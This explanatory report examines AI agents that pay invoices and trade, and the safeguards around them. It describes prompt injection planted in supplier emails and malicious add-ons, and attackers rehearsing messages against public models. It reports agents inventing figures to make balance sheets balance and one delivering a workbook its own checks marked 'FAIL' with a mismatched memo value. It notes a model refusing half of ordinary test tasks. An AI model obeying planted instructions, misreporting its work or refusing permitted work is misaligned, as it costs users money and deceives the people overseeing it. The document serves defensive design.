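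Conventional software keeps instructions and data apart. When a customer types "send everything to my account" into the reference field of a bank transfer, the bank's software stores the words and prints them on a statement. It doesn't treat them as an instruction, because the programmer has fixed what the software does with that field.

A language model has no such fixed separation. The developer's rules, the owner's request and the supplier's email all reach it as one sequence of tokens, and any of them can influence the next token it produces. Developers mark which text comes from whom and train models to prioritize the developer's and user's instructions. This makes a model less likely to follow instructions in a stranger's email, but can't guarantee that it never will.

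Some of what strangers write in emails should change what the assistant does. It needs the invoice to find the amount to pay, and it should take into account a supplier's note that the invoice replaces an earlier one. A developer therefore can't solve the problem of planted instructions by telling the model to ignore everything in emails. The assistant has to work out which parts to act on. People face the same problem, and fraudsters have long persuaded bookkeepers to pay invoices into new accounts.

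The danger depends on what else the model can do. If the assistant only summarises mail, a planted instruction may make the summary misleading. If it pays invoices but reads only what the owner types, strangers cannot reach it. If it both reads incoming mail and pays invoices, anyone who knows the firm's email address can try to give orders to software that controls its bank account. Lobstar Wilde was open to strangers by design, and a single message from one of them set off a payment without any hidden instruction.

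Jiang and Wu (2026), in *Conversations Risk Detection LLMs in Financial Agents via Multi-Stage Generative Rollout*, argue that financial agents are especially vulnerable because other software acts on their mistakes, so a bad answer can lead to a real loss. They warn that an attacker can spread a harmful request over several messages that each look ordinary, so a filter that checks one message at a time may miss it. They also cite research in which planted instructions passed from one agent to another.

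Jiang and Wu built FinSec, a filter that examines whole conversations between users and financial agents. In their tests, 9.09 percent of attacks succeeded. This rate measures how well the filter recognises dangerous conversations. It doesn't measure how often a leading agent with a real bank account would obey a planted instruction, which would depend on the model, its tools and the attacker's effort.

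Even a low success rate per attempt can understate the risk, because attackers can try again. If each attempt has a one-in-eleven chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes eleven attempts has about a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once. In practice, attempts are not independent. A model that resists a message once will often resist it again, but an attacker can reuse a message that works, and can test messages on a publicly available assistant before sending any to the firm.

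This makes planted instructions different from the errors in earlier sections. A misread scan occurs by chance, whereas an attacker picks the account, the amount and perhaps the time, such as a Friday evening when the owner is away. Testing an assistant on thousands of genuine invoices shows a firm how often it makes mistakes on them, but not how it responds to deliberate attempts to mislead it.

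### Malicious add-ons

Owners can also introduce the problem themselves by installing an add-on. An add-on typically contains program code, written instructions for the model, or both, which let the agent use another service or do a new kind of task. Lobstar Wilde, for instance, could search the web, analyse images and trade because Pash had connected it to other services.

For an attacker, an add-on has an advantage over a planted email because the owner has told the agent to trust the add-on. The agent receives the add-on's instructions as guidance on how to do the job, and the add-on's code may run with the same access as the agent. A malicious add-on that claims to convert currencies could therefore misuse files or passwords it doesn't need.

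Reviewing an add-on is harder than reviewing ordinary software. A programmer can read code and work out what it does, but the effect of an add-on's written instructions depends on the model and on the other text in its input. The supplier can also change the add-on after the owner has checked it. Even an add-on written in good faith can cause trouble, as an overlong tool name did in Pash's case.

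### Who bears the loss

According to an analysis by the law firm Gamma Law, summarised in PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026), software has no legal personhood in the United States. It can't own property or owe damages, so responsibility for an agent's mistakes has to fall on the user, the developer, the company that runs the service or some other legal person.

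Contracts for trading agents mostly leave the risk of bad investment decisions with the customer. Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) compares the terms of several American platforms and finds that all of them do this.

| Platform | What the customer accepts | Limits on the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Robinhood | All risk for trades the agent makes | A separate account with its own money, and a notification for each trade |
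| Public | Responsibility for checking the strategy and the instructions | The customer approves each agent before it starts |
| SoFi (Composer) | The final decision on every trade | The customer sets the rules in advance and can test them on past prices |
| Coinbase for Agents | Full responsibility for trading | A separate account, with limits on the money, the assets and the size of each trade |

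The insurance on American brokerage accounts doesn't cover unwanted trades either. It replaces up to $500,000 of a customer's assets if they go missing when a broker fails. The separate accounts probably protect customers better than any promise in the terms, because an agent can't lose money it has no access to. Coinbase's limit on the size of each trade resembles the check that Lobstar Wilde lacked.

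The main American law on payments from bank accounts is the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, implemented through Regulation E. It limits what consumers lose to unauthorised transfers. Someone who reports a stolen card or password within two business days of learning of the theft loses at most $50. After that, the limit rises to $500. If a consumer doesn't report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days of the bank statement that shows it, they can lose the full amount of later unauthorised transfers. The Act protects only personal accounts, so a firm that pays invoices has to rely on its contract with the bank and on other commercial law.

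A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer starts it without permission and the consumer gets no benefit. But if a consumer gives another person a card or password, that person's transfers do not count as unauthorised until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting them. For example, a father who lends his daughter a bank card for groceries can't reclaim the money from the bank if she buys a bicycle.

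A customer who gives an agent a password is in a similar position to the father. The exception refers to a person, which an agent is not, but that may not help the customer. The bank can reply that the agent is a tool, like a web browser, so the customer made the transfer. The customer bears the loss whether the agent is treated as a person or as a tool.

Payments caused by planted instructions are harder to classify. A customer could argue that the attacker started the transfer without permission, as a thief with a stolen password does. The bank could argue that the payment is more like one a fraudster tricks a customer into sending, a loss that the Act generally leaves with the customer. *Can You Get Your Money Back* (Bramwell, 2026) describes the legal protections after an agent's mistake as murky.

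Banks began to take a position on customers' use of AI agents in autumn 2026. *JPMorgan Chase Restricts External AI Agents From Directly Accessing Customer Bank Accounts* (Faridi, 2026) reports that JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said on 13 October that uncontrolled access by outside agents would put customers and the bank at unacceptable risk. In November, *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (Michelle, 2026) reported that large banks were warning customers they might have to pay for an agent's errors. *AI Agent Liability* (Inteligencia, 2026) names Citi, PNC and Citizens and describes their position more strongly, saying that they hold customers liable for whatever agents do with the customers' accounts.

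Such terms may protect banks less than they appear to. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act does not let consumers sign away the rights it gives them, so if a court decides that an agent's transfer was unauthorised, the bank can't avoid the Act's limits on customer liability by citing its contract. If the court decides that the customer authorised the transfer, those limits wouldn't have applied anyway. PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reports that California is examining whether major banks are unfairly shifting these losses to customers.

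Customers may also struggle to prove what happened. The bank sees a login with the right password and a payment that looks like any other, while the customer may have only the agent's own report of what it did. Robinhood's support staff can compare the customer's instruction with the agent's trades to at least see whether the agent did what the customer asked, but a bank that never saw the instruction can't make that comparison.

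## Why an interface run wholly by a model is judged risky

When a customer has only the agent's own report, a mistake is hard to notice as well as hard to prove.

In January 2024, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, warned against relying on interfaces run wholly by a model. His warning, in *Prospects and Challenges of Crypto+AI Applications* (Buterin, 2024), concerned wallets, the programs people use to hold and send cryptocurrency. Some wallets already warned users about scams, or simulated a transaction so that users could see its expected result before signing. Buterin thought AI could add plain explanations of what a user was about to sign, or point out that a token with a famous name was a fake. But he judged that "pure AI interfaces are probably too risky at the moment" (quoted in Blockhead, 2024), because they make other kinds of error more likely.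 He considered AI combined with a conventional interface viable.

Buterin offered this as a personal opinion and did not list the other kinds of error. He was writing about cryptocurrency, where a mistaken payment usually can't be reversed. A fuller case against interfaces run wholly by a model has four parts: requests in ordinary language leave details open, the model that misreads a request also reports on the result, the user can't see the system directly, and attackers can practise on the same model. Buterin develops only the last.

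### Details that a request leaves open

A business owner who tells a model in a chat to "pay the supplier next week" hasn't specified the invoice, the day or the account to pay from. The model can choose a date without mentioning that the owner left it open. A payment form has a field for each of these details, and the bank's software won't accept the form while one is empty. The owner may still enter the wrong date but has to choose one.

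Conventional interfaces can also limit what a person can enter. In *Direct Manipulation Interfaces*, Hutchins, Hollan and Norman (1985) note that a user can't point at an object that doesn't exist. An owner who picks a supplier from a list of saved payees can pick the wrong one but can't make up an account number, whereas a model could.

Vague wording is probably the easiest of the four problems to fix. A model can ask which invoice the owner means, and a developer can require it to fill in every field before it pays. But the owner also has to see those fields. If the form is hidden from the owner, the model still has to choose a date, but the owner won't know which one it chose.

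### A report that repeats the mistake

Suppose the assistant mistakenly copies the account number from another supplier's invoice, sends the money and reports that it has paid the right supplier. The report is wrong because of the same mistake. If the owner asks whether the payment went to the right account, the assistant may check its notes, find the same wrong number and say yes.

Reading the assistant's messages carefully doesn't reveal a wrong account number if the messages repeat the mistake. If the assistant uses a wrong account in one payment out of 1,000, an owner who reads only its messages still loses one payment in 1,000. Comparing each payment with its invoice, and noticing nine out of ten wrong numbers, would reduce the losses to one in 10,000.

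A model can sometimes catch its own error by rereading the original invoice. But the owner can't tell from the message whether it did so, or whether it read the invoice correctly the second time.

### Losing sight of the system

Hutchins and colleagues describe two gaps that any interface has to bridge. The gulf of execution lies between what a person wants and the commands the system accepts. The gulf of evaluation lies between the system's state and the person's understanding of whether they got what they wanted. They illustrate the second gap with a water tank whose gauge shows only the current level. Someone who needs to control how fast the water rises must watch the gauge for a while and work out the speed. A display of the speed removes that work.

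A language model can make the gulf of execution very small, because the owner can ask for a payment without learning any menus. Its effect on the gulf of evaluation is less clear. "You will run out of cash in May" is easier to understand than a list of 300 transactions, but the owner can't tell from the sentence whether it is true.

Hutchins and colleagues described two kinds of interface long before chatbots, but their distinction fits chatbots well. In some interfaces, a person acts on objects visible on the screen. In others, the person and the system converse about a world the person can't see, and the interface stands between the person and that world. They did not think conversation was always worse, since language is good at describing repeated or abstract tasks.

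Donald Norman (1990), in *The Problem of Automation*, argues that accidents with automated equipment in dangerous industries come from poor feedback, not from automation itself. The equipment of the time could take over from people, but it could not handle every abnormal situation or keep its operators informed. Norman thought that designers should make it either less intelligent or more intelligent.

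Current language models seem to be in the same awkward range. An assistant may handle hundreds of invoices correctly and then fail on one, and an owner who has seen only "Done" for months is poorly prepared to take over. If Norman is right, showing the bank's own list of payments beside the chat would reduce the danger even if the model didn't improve.

### Attackers who can practise

If anyone can install a wallet with an AI assistant, a scammer can too. Buterin points out that the scammer can then rewrite a scam until the assistant stops flagging it.

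As with planted instructions, a low success rate per attempt gives little protection against someone who can keep trying. A scammer can practise on a private copy of an assistant, which isn't possible with a human bookkeeper. Firms don't see the failed attempts, and the scammer can send the version that works to every firm that uses the same assistant.

Keeping the model secret gives only limited protection against attackers. Buterin quotes a 2016 machine learning paper reporting that an input designed to fool one model often fools another trained for the same task. An attacker can therefore train a substitute model and test attacks on it. Buterin suggests strictly limiting who can query the model and how often, but this is difficult for a product meant for the public.

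People have a financial incentive to manipulate a model that controls money. ForkLog's *Vitalik Buterin warns against naive AI governance in crypto* (2025) reports Buterin's prediction that if an AI hands out funding, people will plant instructions wherever they can telling it to send them all the money.

This is also an argument against relying too much on the AI in a hybrid interface. Buterin's example was an assistant that warns users about scams, and a scam that has been tested against the assistant until it passes will not trigger a warning. The user can still see the recipient and the amount, though. For judging scams, Buterin prefers a market in which many separately built AI systems compete, so that people keep improving them and no single one decides.

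### The same wrong account on three screens

Suppose the supplier's account number ends in 27, but the payment uses one ending in 81, which belongs to another supplier. The interface determines how soon the owner can discover the error.

With a form, the owner selects the supplier from the saved payees or copies the account number from the invoice. European account numbers contain check digits, so the bank's software rejects almost any mistyped number. But it accepts the number ending in 81, because that account exists. The owner can still notice the error before any money moves by comparing the form or the confirmation page with the invoice.

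In a chat interface, the owner asks the assistant to pay the invoice and reads that it has done so. The account number may never appear. If it does, the owner has to find the invoice to check it, and has little reason to do that after reading that the job is finished. The owner probably learns that something is wrong when the supplier sends a reminder, perhaps a month later. Even then, an owner who asks the assistant will read that the payment went through, for the right amount and on the right day. To find the error, the owner has to look at the bank's record or ask the supplier for its account number.

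With a hybrid screen, the assistant prepares the payment and the owner sees the number ending in 81 next to the stored number ending in 27, with the invoice beside them. The owner can spot the mismatch before the money is sent. A new supplier has no stored number, so the owner can check the number only against the invoice.

The hybrid screen works only if ordinary software takes the number from the payment request that will go to the bank. If the model writes the confirmation message, it may correctly state the number on the invoice while the request contains a different one. The owner would then approve the payment without seeing the number in the request. An "Approve" button under a chat message gives the owner no more information than the message alone, even though it looks like a hybrid interface.

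### Direct control or delegation

Researchers argued about these questions well before language models. In 1997, Shneiderman and Maes debated at two conferences whether people should control software themselves or delegate tasks to it (*Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents*).

Ben Shneiderman, of the University of Maryland, coined the term "direct manipulation" for interfaces that keep the objects of interest visible, let people act on them by pointing or pressing buttons, and show the result of each reversible step at once. One of his demonstrations plotted the cases of 4,700 young offenders by age and by the number of days until officials decided on their treatment. The rules allowed 25 days, and anyone could see that many cases had taken far longer. The plot also showed strange lines, which turned out to be groups of people arrested together in drug raids. Shneiderman argued that nobody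 could program an agent to anticipate everything a person might notice in such a picture. A current model might well find the drug raids, but his other argument, that people take responsibility for results only when they understand and control what the system does, doesn't depend on the technology.

Pattie Maes, of the MIT Media Laboratory, replied that computers gave people access to more information than any screen could organise, and that people delegate all the time. Maes did not want to repair a car, however good the tools, and was happy to leave the work to a mechanic. One of the laboratory's agents sold second-hand goods. A student could tell it to ask $12 for a U2 album, accept no less than $9 and lower the price only towards the end of two months, and the agent would haggle within those limits.

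Maes and Shneiderman disagreed less than the title of their debate suggests. Maes said that agents complement direct manipulation and that users must be able to bypass them. Shneiderman accepted that software could adapt out of users' sight, as long as the interface stayed predictable.

When an audience member asked about medical systems and cockpits, neither Maes nor Shneiderman defended a fully AI-mediated interface for such high-stakes decisions. Maes said she had deliberately worked on tasks where mistakes do little harm, such as suggesting web pages, because it would be very hard to build agents that are always right. Shneiderman said that operators who can't predict an automated system tend to switch it off in an emergency, even when it could help them.

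Shneiderman was too pessimistic about interfaces that use ordinary language. He pointed to several failed products and concluded that people preferred direct manipulation. The popularity of chatbots shows that many people like to ask for things in words, but it does not show that they can check the results. Later work has tried to combine the two approaches. *DirectGPT* (2023), for example, presents a direct manipulation interface for language models.

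### When the conventional screen is wrong

On 21 February 2025, thieves took more than $1.4 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit by falsifying what a conventional screen showed. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) explains that Bybit kept the money in a wallet that required approval from at least three people. Another company, Safe, supplied the wallet's software. The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025) reports that the attackers apparently got into a Safe developer's computer and used it to add a script aimed at Bybit.

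The people who approved the transaction believed they were making a routine transfer between two of Bybit's wallets. Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said in Blockworks' *$1.4B Bybit hack raises questions over Safe’s transaction security* that they all saw the correct address. Hacken's *Bybit Hack* reports that they had approved a change to the code that controlled the wallet, which allowed the attackers to empty it. The attackers had tested their method three days earlier, so attacks on systems without AI can be rehearsed too.

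The Bybit theft shows that buttons and fields do not by themselves make an interface safe, and that several approvals can give little more protection than one, because all the signers relied on the same falsified screen. Check Point Research's *The Bybit Incident* concludes that wallets with several signers are not secure if someone can deceive the signers.

But the case also supports part of the argument against fully AI-mediated interfaces. Bybit's signers relied on the same software to prepare the transaction and to describe it. They could also have checked the transaction on a separate hardware device, but Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* reports that they approved it without checking the full details there. A second view protects people only if it doesn't depend on the first and they look at it. The thieves had to break into a supplier's systems to falsify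 Bybit's screen, whereas a model can give a false report by accident.

### Slips, access and fake websites

Filling in forms by hand also causes errors. Hutchins and colleagues acknowledge that direct manipulation makes users responsible for precision and is poorly suited to repetitive work. A German account number has 22 characters, so an owner who enters 200 new suppliers by hand has to type 4,400 characters correctly, and check digits don't catch a mistyped amount. This is a good reason to let software fill in the form, but not to hide the completed form from the owner.

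Access is a harder problem. At the 1997 debate, an audience member asked how a blind person could use Shneiderman's displays, and mentioned older people who struggle to search long lists. Shneiderman agreed that the concern was legitimate but said many blind users navigate well by spatial relationships. For someone who can't manage a bank's website, the alternative to a spoken assistant may be to give a relative the password, which has risks too. In *The Mills Review*, a report for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, Sheldon Mills (2026) suggests that well-designed AI could greatly improve results for people who need more support, but that unequal access to good tools could leave others further behind.

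A second view can also be spoken. Before a payment goes out, the bank could phone the customer and have ordinary software read out the recipient and the amount from the payment request. The customer would get an independent check without having to read a screen.

An assistant might also protect people from fake websites. Many frauds depend on a page that looks like the real bank or wallet, and a person whose assistant connects directly to the bank doesn't have to visit a website. CryptoRank reports that Buterin has made a similar point about cryptocurrency, where AI could remove the need for many separate interfaces and so give scammers fewer openings. This protection depends on the assistant having the bank's correct address, because an assistant that searches the web for it could end up on the fake page itself. In the workflow Buterin now recommends, according to Traders Union's *Vitalik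 Buterin urges caution when using AI in crypto wallets*, the user still approves each transaction by hand.

### How long the judgement will hold

Buterin wrote "at the moment" almost three years ago, and models have improved a great deal since. Better models produce clearer questions and fewer mistakes, so checking every payment will eventually no longer be worth the effort.

A firm that pays 2,000 invoices a year, averaging 5,000 euros each, loses an average of 1,000 euros a year if one payment in 10,000 goes to a wrong account and the firm never recovers the money. If a check takes ten seconds and staff time costs 40 euros an hour, checking every payment costs about 220 euros a year, so it is worthwhile if it catches more than about 22 percent of the errors. If the error rate falls to one in 100,000, the expected loss is only 100 euros a year and checking costs more than it could save.

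The same calculation gives a different result for a payment of 500,000 euros. Even at an error rate of one in 100,000, the expected loss is five euros, while the check costs about 11 cents. The calculation assumes that errors happen by chance, so it leaves out losses from fraud. A firm can only estimate its error rate if somebody compares payments with invoices, and that person needs a way to see the payments that doesn't rely on the model.

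### How far agent payments have spread

People already make payments through AI agents on a large scale. The Mills Review reports that the Chinese payment service Alipay processed 120 million transactions started by agents in one week of February 2026. The figure doesn't show how many of these transactions users confirmed on a screen, so it can't show how common fully AI-mediated payments are. It also doesn't show how many went wrong.

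The review describes five roles for a person working with AI, from an operator who uses it as a tool to an observer who lets it act within agreed limits. Between these is an approver, who authorises important steps, such as a transfer that the AI has prepared. The approver's interface is close to a hybrid one. An observer may also have a hybrid interface, but only if the information about what the AI did comes from a source other than the AI.

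For the review, the research firm Yonder Consulting surveyed 5,026 British bank customers online in April 2026. It found that 36 percent would use AI that only assists them with their finances, 30 percent would use AI that acts with their permission, and 20 percent would use AI that acts on its own within goals they set. Among people who already used AI, 28 percent would let it act on its own in this way. Of all respondents, 24 percent said nothing would persuade them to use AI in financial services. Respondents were answering about imagined products, and an online survey leaves out people who don't use the internet, so actual use could be quite different.

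People who use AI for their finances mostly ask it to explain and compare things, then make the final choice themselves. They use it more for difficult matters than for routine ones. Among people who review their investments, 20 percent said they used AI to help, compared with 7 percent of those dealing with bills and subscriptions. This is almost the reverse of Maes's approach, since a bad investment does more harm than a bad web page and takes longer to discover. Only 40 percent of all respondents knew that they would have no formal route to compensation if financial advice from a general-purpose AI service went wrong.

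## Fixed rules and software that check or replace the model

Ordinary software can stop some of a model's errors before anyone has to ask for compensation. The table shows how seven safeguards would apply to the payment of the 18,400-euro invoice. A firm could put them between the owner's request and the bank, and they are listed roughly in the order the request would reach them.

| Device | What goes in | What it blocks | What still gets through |
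|---|---|---|---|
| Typed fields | An amount, an account number and a date | An empty field, or an amount such as "about 18,000" | A valid date that the owner didn't want |
| Calculation in code | The invoice lines and the tax rate | Mistakes in adding up | A line that the model misread |
| Accounting identities | The finished accounts | Totals that contradict each other | An error that changes both totals equally |
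| Limits and lists | The payment request | Large payments and unknown accounts | A payment to the wrong supplier on the list |
| Simulation | The request and a copy of the accounts | A result that breaks a rule, such as an empty account | A wrong result that looks normal |
| Signed authorisation | The terms the owner signed and the final purchase | Changes made after signing | A mistake in the signed terms |
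| Separating instructions from data | The owner's request, kept apart from incoming emails | Extra actions planted in an email | A false account number in an email |

Any of these checks can act as a hard gate if the payment can't go ahead without passing it, but a check is only advisory if the model can ignore the result.

### Exact values

A typed field accepts only one kind of value, such as a date or a whole number, so software can reject a tool call in which a field is empty or has the wrong form. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a set of technical rules for purchases by AI agents, the *Payment Mandate* gives amounts as whole numbers in the currency's smallest unit. For example, $279.99 becomes 27999.

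Requiring the model to enter amounts as a whole number of cents makes it resolve ambiguous amounts, but doesn't ensure that it resolves them correctly. A German supplier may write 18,400 euros as "18.400", which an American reader could take for 18 euros and 40 cents. The correct entry is 1840000, but the software would also accept 1840, because that is a whole number.

Programmers can get units wrong too. AP2 defines the maximum payment as a whole number of cents, but the example beside the definition gives a maximum of 100.50. Software that read this as cents would refuse almost every purchase, which is inconvenient but safe. It would be worse if a programmer entered a $100 limit as 10,000 cents and the software compared it with a payment in dollars, because it would then allow payments of up to $10,000.

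Exact requests also leave less room for attackers. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that attacks using planted text on Gemini 2.5 Flash in a simulated bank succeeded 66.7 percent of the time when the user left the most for the agent to decide, and 13.9 percent of the time when the user specified everything. These rates are rough because there were few banking tasks. A form gives this protection only if the owner fills it in, because the model might copy exact values from a stranger's email.

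### Calculation in code

Mao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Generative AI Across Financial Institutions*, recommend that the model interpret a financial task and choose the tools, while specialised software does the arithmetic. They give no measurements. This division of work probably solves only a small part of the problem, because most failures in the FinDeepIndicator test began with wrong data.

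Who writes the calculation also matters. Suppose the invoice is for 16,000 euros plus 15 percent tax, and the supplier owes the firm a credit of 1,000 euros. The firm owes 17,250 euros if the credit comes off before tax and 17,400 if it comes off afterwards. A program that an accountant has checked will treat the credit the same way every month. If the model writes new code for each invoice, the computer will carry out that code exactly, but the code may deduct the credit before tax in March and after tax in April.

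### Totals that have to agree

An accounting identity is an equation that holds in any correct set of accounts. For example, a company's assets equal its liabilities plus its equity, and the cash at the end of the cash flow statement equals the cash on the balance sheet. Software can check both with simple arithmetic, using only the figures in the accounts.

In *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents break such rules. They gave 24 agents three years of accounts for each of 48 companies and asked for a five-year forecast and a valuation in a spreadsheet. Ordinary code then checked the spreadsheets for eight serious faults, including a balance sheet that was off by more than 0.1 percent. The table shows the share of finished spreadsheets with each fault for six of the agents.

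| Model | Balance sheet doesn't balance | Cash doesn't agree | At least one of the eight faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 60% | 29% | 79% |
| DeepSeek v4-flash | 56% | 6% | 77% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 46% | 38% | 71% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 40% | 2% | 46% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 8% | 0% | 10% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0% | 0% | 88% |

A single subtraction would therefore have rejected more than half of DeepSeek v4-flash's workbooks. The last row is a reason to run more than one check. Qwen3 235B finished only a third of the tasks. All the workbooks it finished were in balance, but 69 percent contained circular references, in which a cell depends on its own result.

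These rates may overstate how often the models fail in normal use, because Lu and colleagues switched off extended reasoning wherever a provider allowed it. They couldn't turn it off for Claude Fable 5, so the comparison probably favours that model.

A check can correctly detect an error and still have no effect, as happened with a Verizon forecast, one of the workbooks DeepSeek v4-flash produced. All 314 forecast cells contained live formulas, and the workbook met 24 of the 25 applicable requirements. But forecast assets differed from liabilities plus equity by $83 billion in 2026 and $96 billion in 2030, more than a fifth of total assets. The agent had built a page of checks that displayed "FAIL" for all five years, but it delivered the workbook anyway. The accompanying memo gave a share value of roughly $35 to $42, while the workbook gave $108.57.

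Fixed code outside the agent's control could have withheld the workbook. It could also have copied the workbook's share value into the memo so that the two values could not differ, but neither step would have determined what the shares were worth.

An agent can also satisfy an identity dishonestly. Krumdick and colleagues caught agents inserting invented values to make balance sheets balance. Even without invented values, a workbook can balance while its assumptions are poor. Lu and colleagues had 55 people do some of the same tasks. Of the workbooks that senior analysts finished, 17 percent had at least one of the eight faults, compared with 10 percent for Claude Fable 5. The analysts still scored 88.3 overall, against 53.4 for the model, because the score also covers matters such as whether the forecasts make sense for the company.

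No equation can settle those matters, because professionals disagree about them. When two analysts independently valued the same company, their estimates of its share price typically differed by 25 percent. Software can at most check that an assumption lies in the range that professionals use. Lu and colleagues tested such ranges, industry by industry, on figures they had not used to set the ranges. The ranges accepted 81 percent of the genuine figures and rejected 66 percent of fakes, which were genuine figures shifted by twice the usual disagreement between analysts. With error rates this high, the check is better suited to flagging assumptions for a person to review than to rejecting them automatically.

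### Limits and lists of allowed recipients

Software can enforce a payment limit by checking only the amount, and a list of allowed recipients by checking only the account number. Both checks work regardless of what caused the error, so a limit would have stopped Lobstar Wilde's transfer whether the agent forgot its balance or misplaced a decimal point.

An agent can get around a limit on single payments by splitting the invoice, but a weekly limit on the total paid to one supplier would block the second part. AP2 includes both kinds of limit, with a range for each payment and a budget across repeated payments. To enforce the budget, the software has to keep a record of what the agent has already spent. If two requests arrive at the same moment, the software has to record the first before it checks the second, or it may approve both even if together they exceed the budget.

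A list of allowed recipients may not catch the wrong account from the earlier example, which ends in 81, because it belongs to another of the firm's suppliers and is probably on the list. A rule that the money must go to the account stored for the supplier named on the invoice would catch it. The software could also require the amount to match an unpaid invoice and refuse a second payment for the same invoice number, so that an assistant that tried again after a lost connection couldn't pay twice.

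These rules work only if the records they rely on are correct. Fraudsters often write to say that a supplier has changed banks. If the assistant can edit the supplier list, such an email can lead it to replace the stored account with the fraudster's, and the payment will then pass the check. The assistant should therefore not have permission to change the list or the limits.

### Simulating the result

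Unlike other checks, a simulation shows the consequences of a request. The software carries out the exact request on a copy of the system and lists what would change. For the invoice, the firm's bank balance might fall from 25,000 to 6,600 euros and its debt to the supplier from 18,400 euros to zero. If the account number were wrong, an accurate simulation would show the money going to a different supplier and the invoice still unpaid.

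A simulation stops a harmful action only if a person or a rule checks the result and rejects it. For example, a rule against gifts that empty an account would have stopped Lobstar Wilde, even without a limit on the number of tokens it could send. Simulation is most useful for irreversible actions, which is why some cryptocurrency wallets already offer it.

A simulation can give a different result from the real transaction, because prices and balances change in the meantime and whoever controls the program it calls may alter that program. The simulation must also run on software that an attacker hasn't compromised. An independent simulation could have shown Bybit's signers what they were really approving, but one supplied through the same compromised software might have been as false as what their screens showed.

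### Signed purchase authorisations

Limits work best when the seller and the payment company can check them too. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to make such checks possible. PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* reports that more than 60 firms supported the launch, including Mastercard and PayPal. The launch version had three kinds of signed record, called mandates. Version 0.2, which Eco's *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol Explained* dates to April 2026, has two, one to authorise the purchase and one to authorise the payment.

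AP2 relies on digital signatures. A signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but others can check. It stops matching if anyone changes the signed text. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes a purchase with the user present in roughly these steps.

1. The agent fills a basket, and the merchant signs the contents and the price.
2. The agent sends the terms to a "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary software, where the user reads and signs them.
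3. The company that holds the user's card details checks the payment authorisation and releases a credential for this purchase.
4. The merchant checks that the user authorised the same basket that it signed, and takes the payment.

The trusted surface must not use a language model, and every check must run in deterministic code, even at a company that uses a model for other work. AP2's *Implementation Considerations* describes the aim as constraining agents without having to trust them.

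If the user will be away, they sign limits in advance instead of a particular basket. In one example from the documentation, an agent may spend up to $200 at one shop within an hour. The agent then signs a purchase of $199, and the companies involved check that it fits the limits. A purchase of $201, or one from another shop, would fail the check.

These signatures block changes made after the user has signed, but the agent writes the terms, so the user can still sign a mistake. If the user asked for a return flight and the agent wrote down a one-way ticket, the user has to notice before signing. The signed records show what the user approved and what the merchant sold, which would help with the problem of proof that bank customers now face. But the signature is also evidence against a user who missed a mistake, so some disputes that are now unclear may be resolved in the merchant's favour.

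The trusted surface can be part of the agent's own application. This is convenient, but a fault or break-in at one company could then affect both the agent and the screen meant to check it. A separate wallet or the phone's own software would be more independent.

AP2 covers purchases from a merchant that signs its baskets, so it doesn't protect the owner who pays an invoice that arrives by email. A similar signature on invoices would let software detect when somebody had replaced the supplier's account number on the way.

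### Keeping planted text from choosing the action

Some defences against planted instructions use a filter meant to recognise them. *AutoDojo* reports a test of one such filter, PIGuard, on an agent running DeepSeek v4-Pro. The filter stopped every attack from a fixed set, but 8.2 percent of newly generated attacks succeeded. The filter also cut the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 89.5 to 54.4 percent.

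Researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere published a design called CaMeL in 2025. It keeps text from strangers away from the model that decides what to do, so it doesn't need to recognise an attack. It builds on the programmer Simon Willison's earlier proposal to divide the work between two models (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026, *Can CaMeLs Talk?*). For the invoice, it would work as follows.

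1. A planning model reads only the owner's request and writes a short program, which finds the invoice, extracts the amount and the account number, and makes the payment.
2. Ordinary software runs the program and fetches the email. The planning model never sees it.
3. A second model reads the email and returns the amount and the account number. It has no tools, so it can't pay or send anything.
4. Before the payment, the software checks where each value came from and whether the firm's rules allow its use.

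If the email contains an instruction to forward the owner's mailbox, the mailbox isn't forwarded, because the program has no step that forwards anything. The second model can't add such a step, even if the email completely fools it.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on five models in simulated offices, banks and travel agencies, where several agents shared each task. For each model, they ran 949 attacks and separately measured how many of 97 ordinary tasks it completed when there was no attack. The table shows four of the models.

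| Model | Successful attacks without CaMeL | Successful attacks with CaMeL | Tasks completed without CaMeL | Tasks completed with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 78% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 76% | 42% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 69% | 54% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 87% | 73% |

Across all five models, CaMeL reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 12.9 to 0.2 percent on average, but the benefit differed greatly between older and newer models. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in this test without CaMeL, so adding it prevented no attacks, and the model completed about 13 percentage points fewer tasks. CaMeL can still be useful for such a model, because the test used only attacks that were fixed in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues point to a larger study in which attackers who adapted their messages had some success against every leading model.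 CaMeL's main advantage is that its protection doesn't depend on how the attacker words the message.

Reports differ somewhat on how much CaMeL reduces the number of tasks an agent completes. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its performance on ordinary tasks as comparable to that of an unprotected agent. The later figures are less favourable, at least when several agents work together. Claude Fable 5's figures are hard to interpret because it refused about half of the ordinary tasks, perhaps mistaking the test environment for an attack. Excluding the refused tasks, it completed 91 percent without CaMeL and 84 percent with it.

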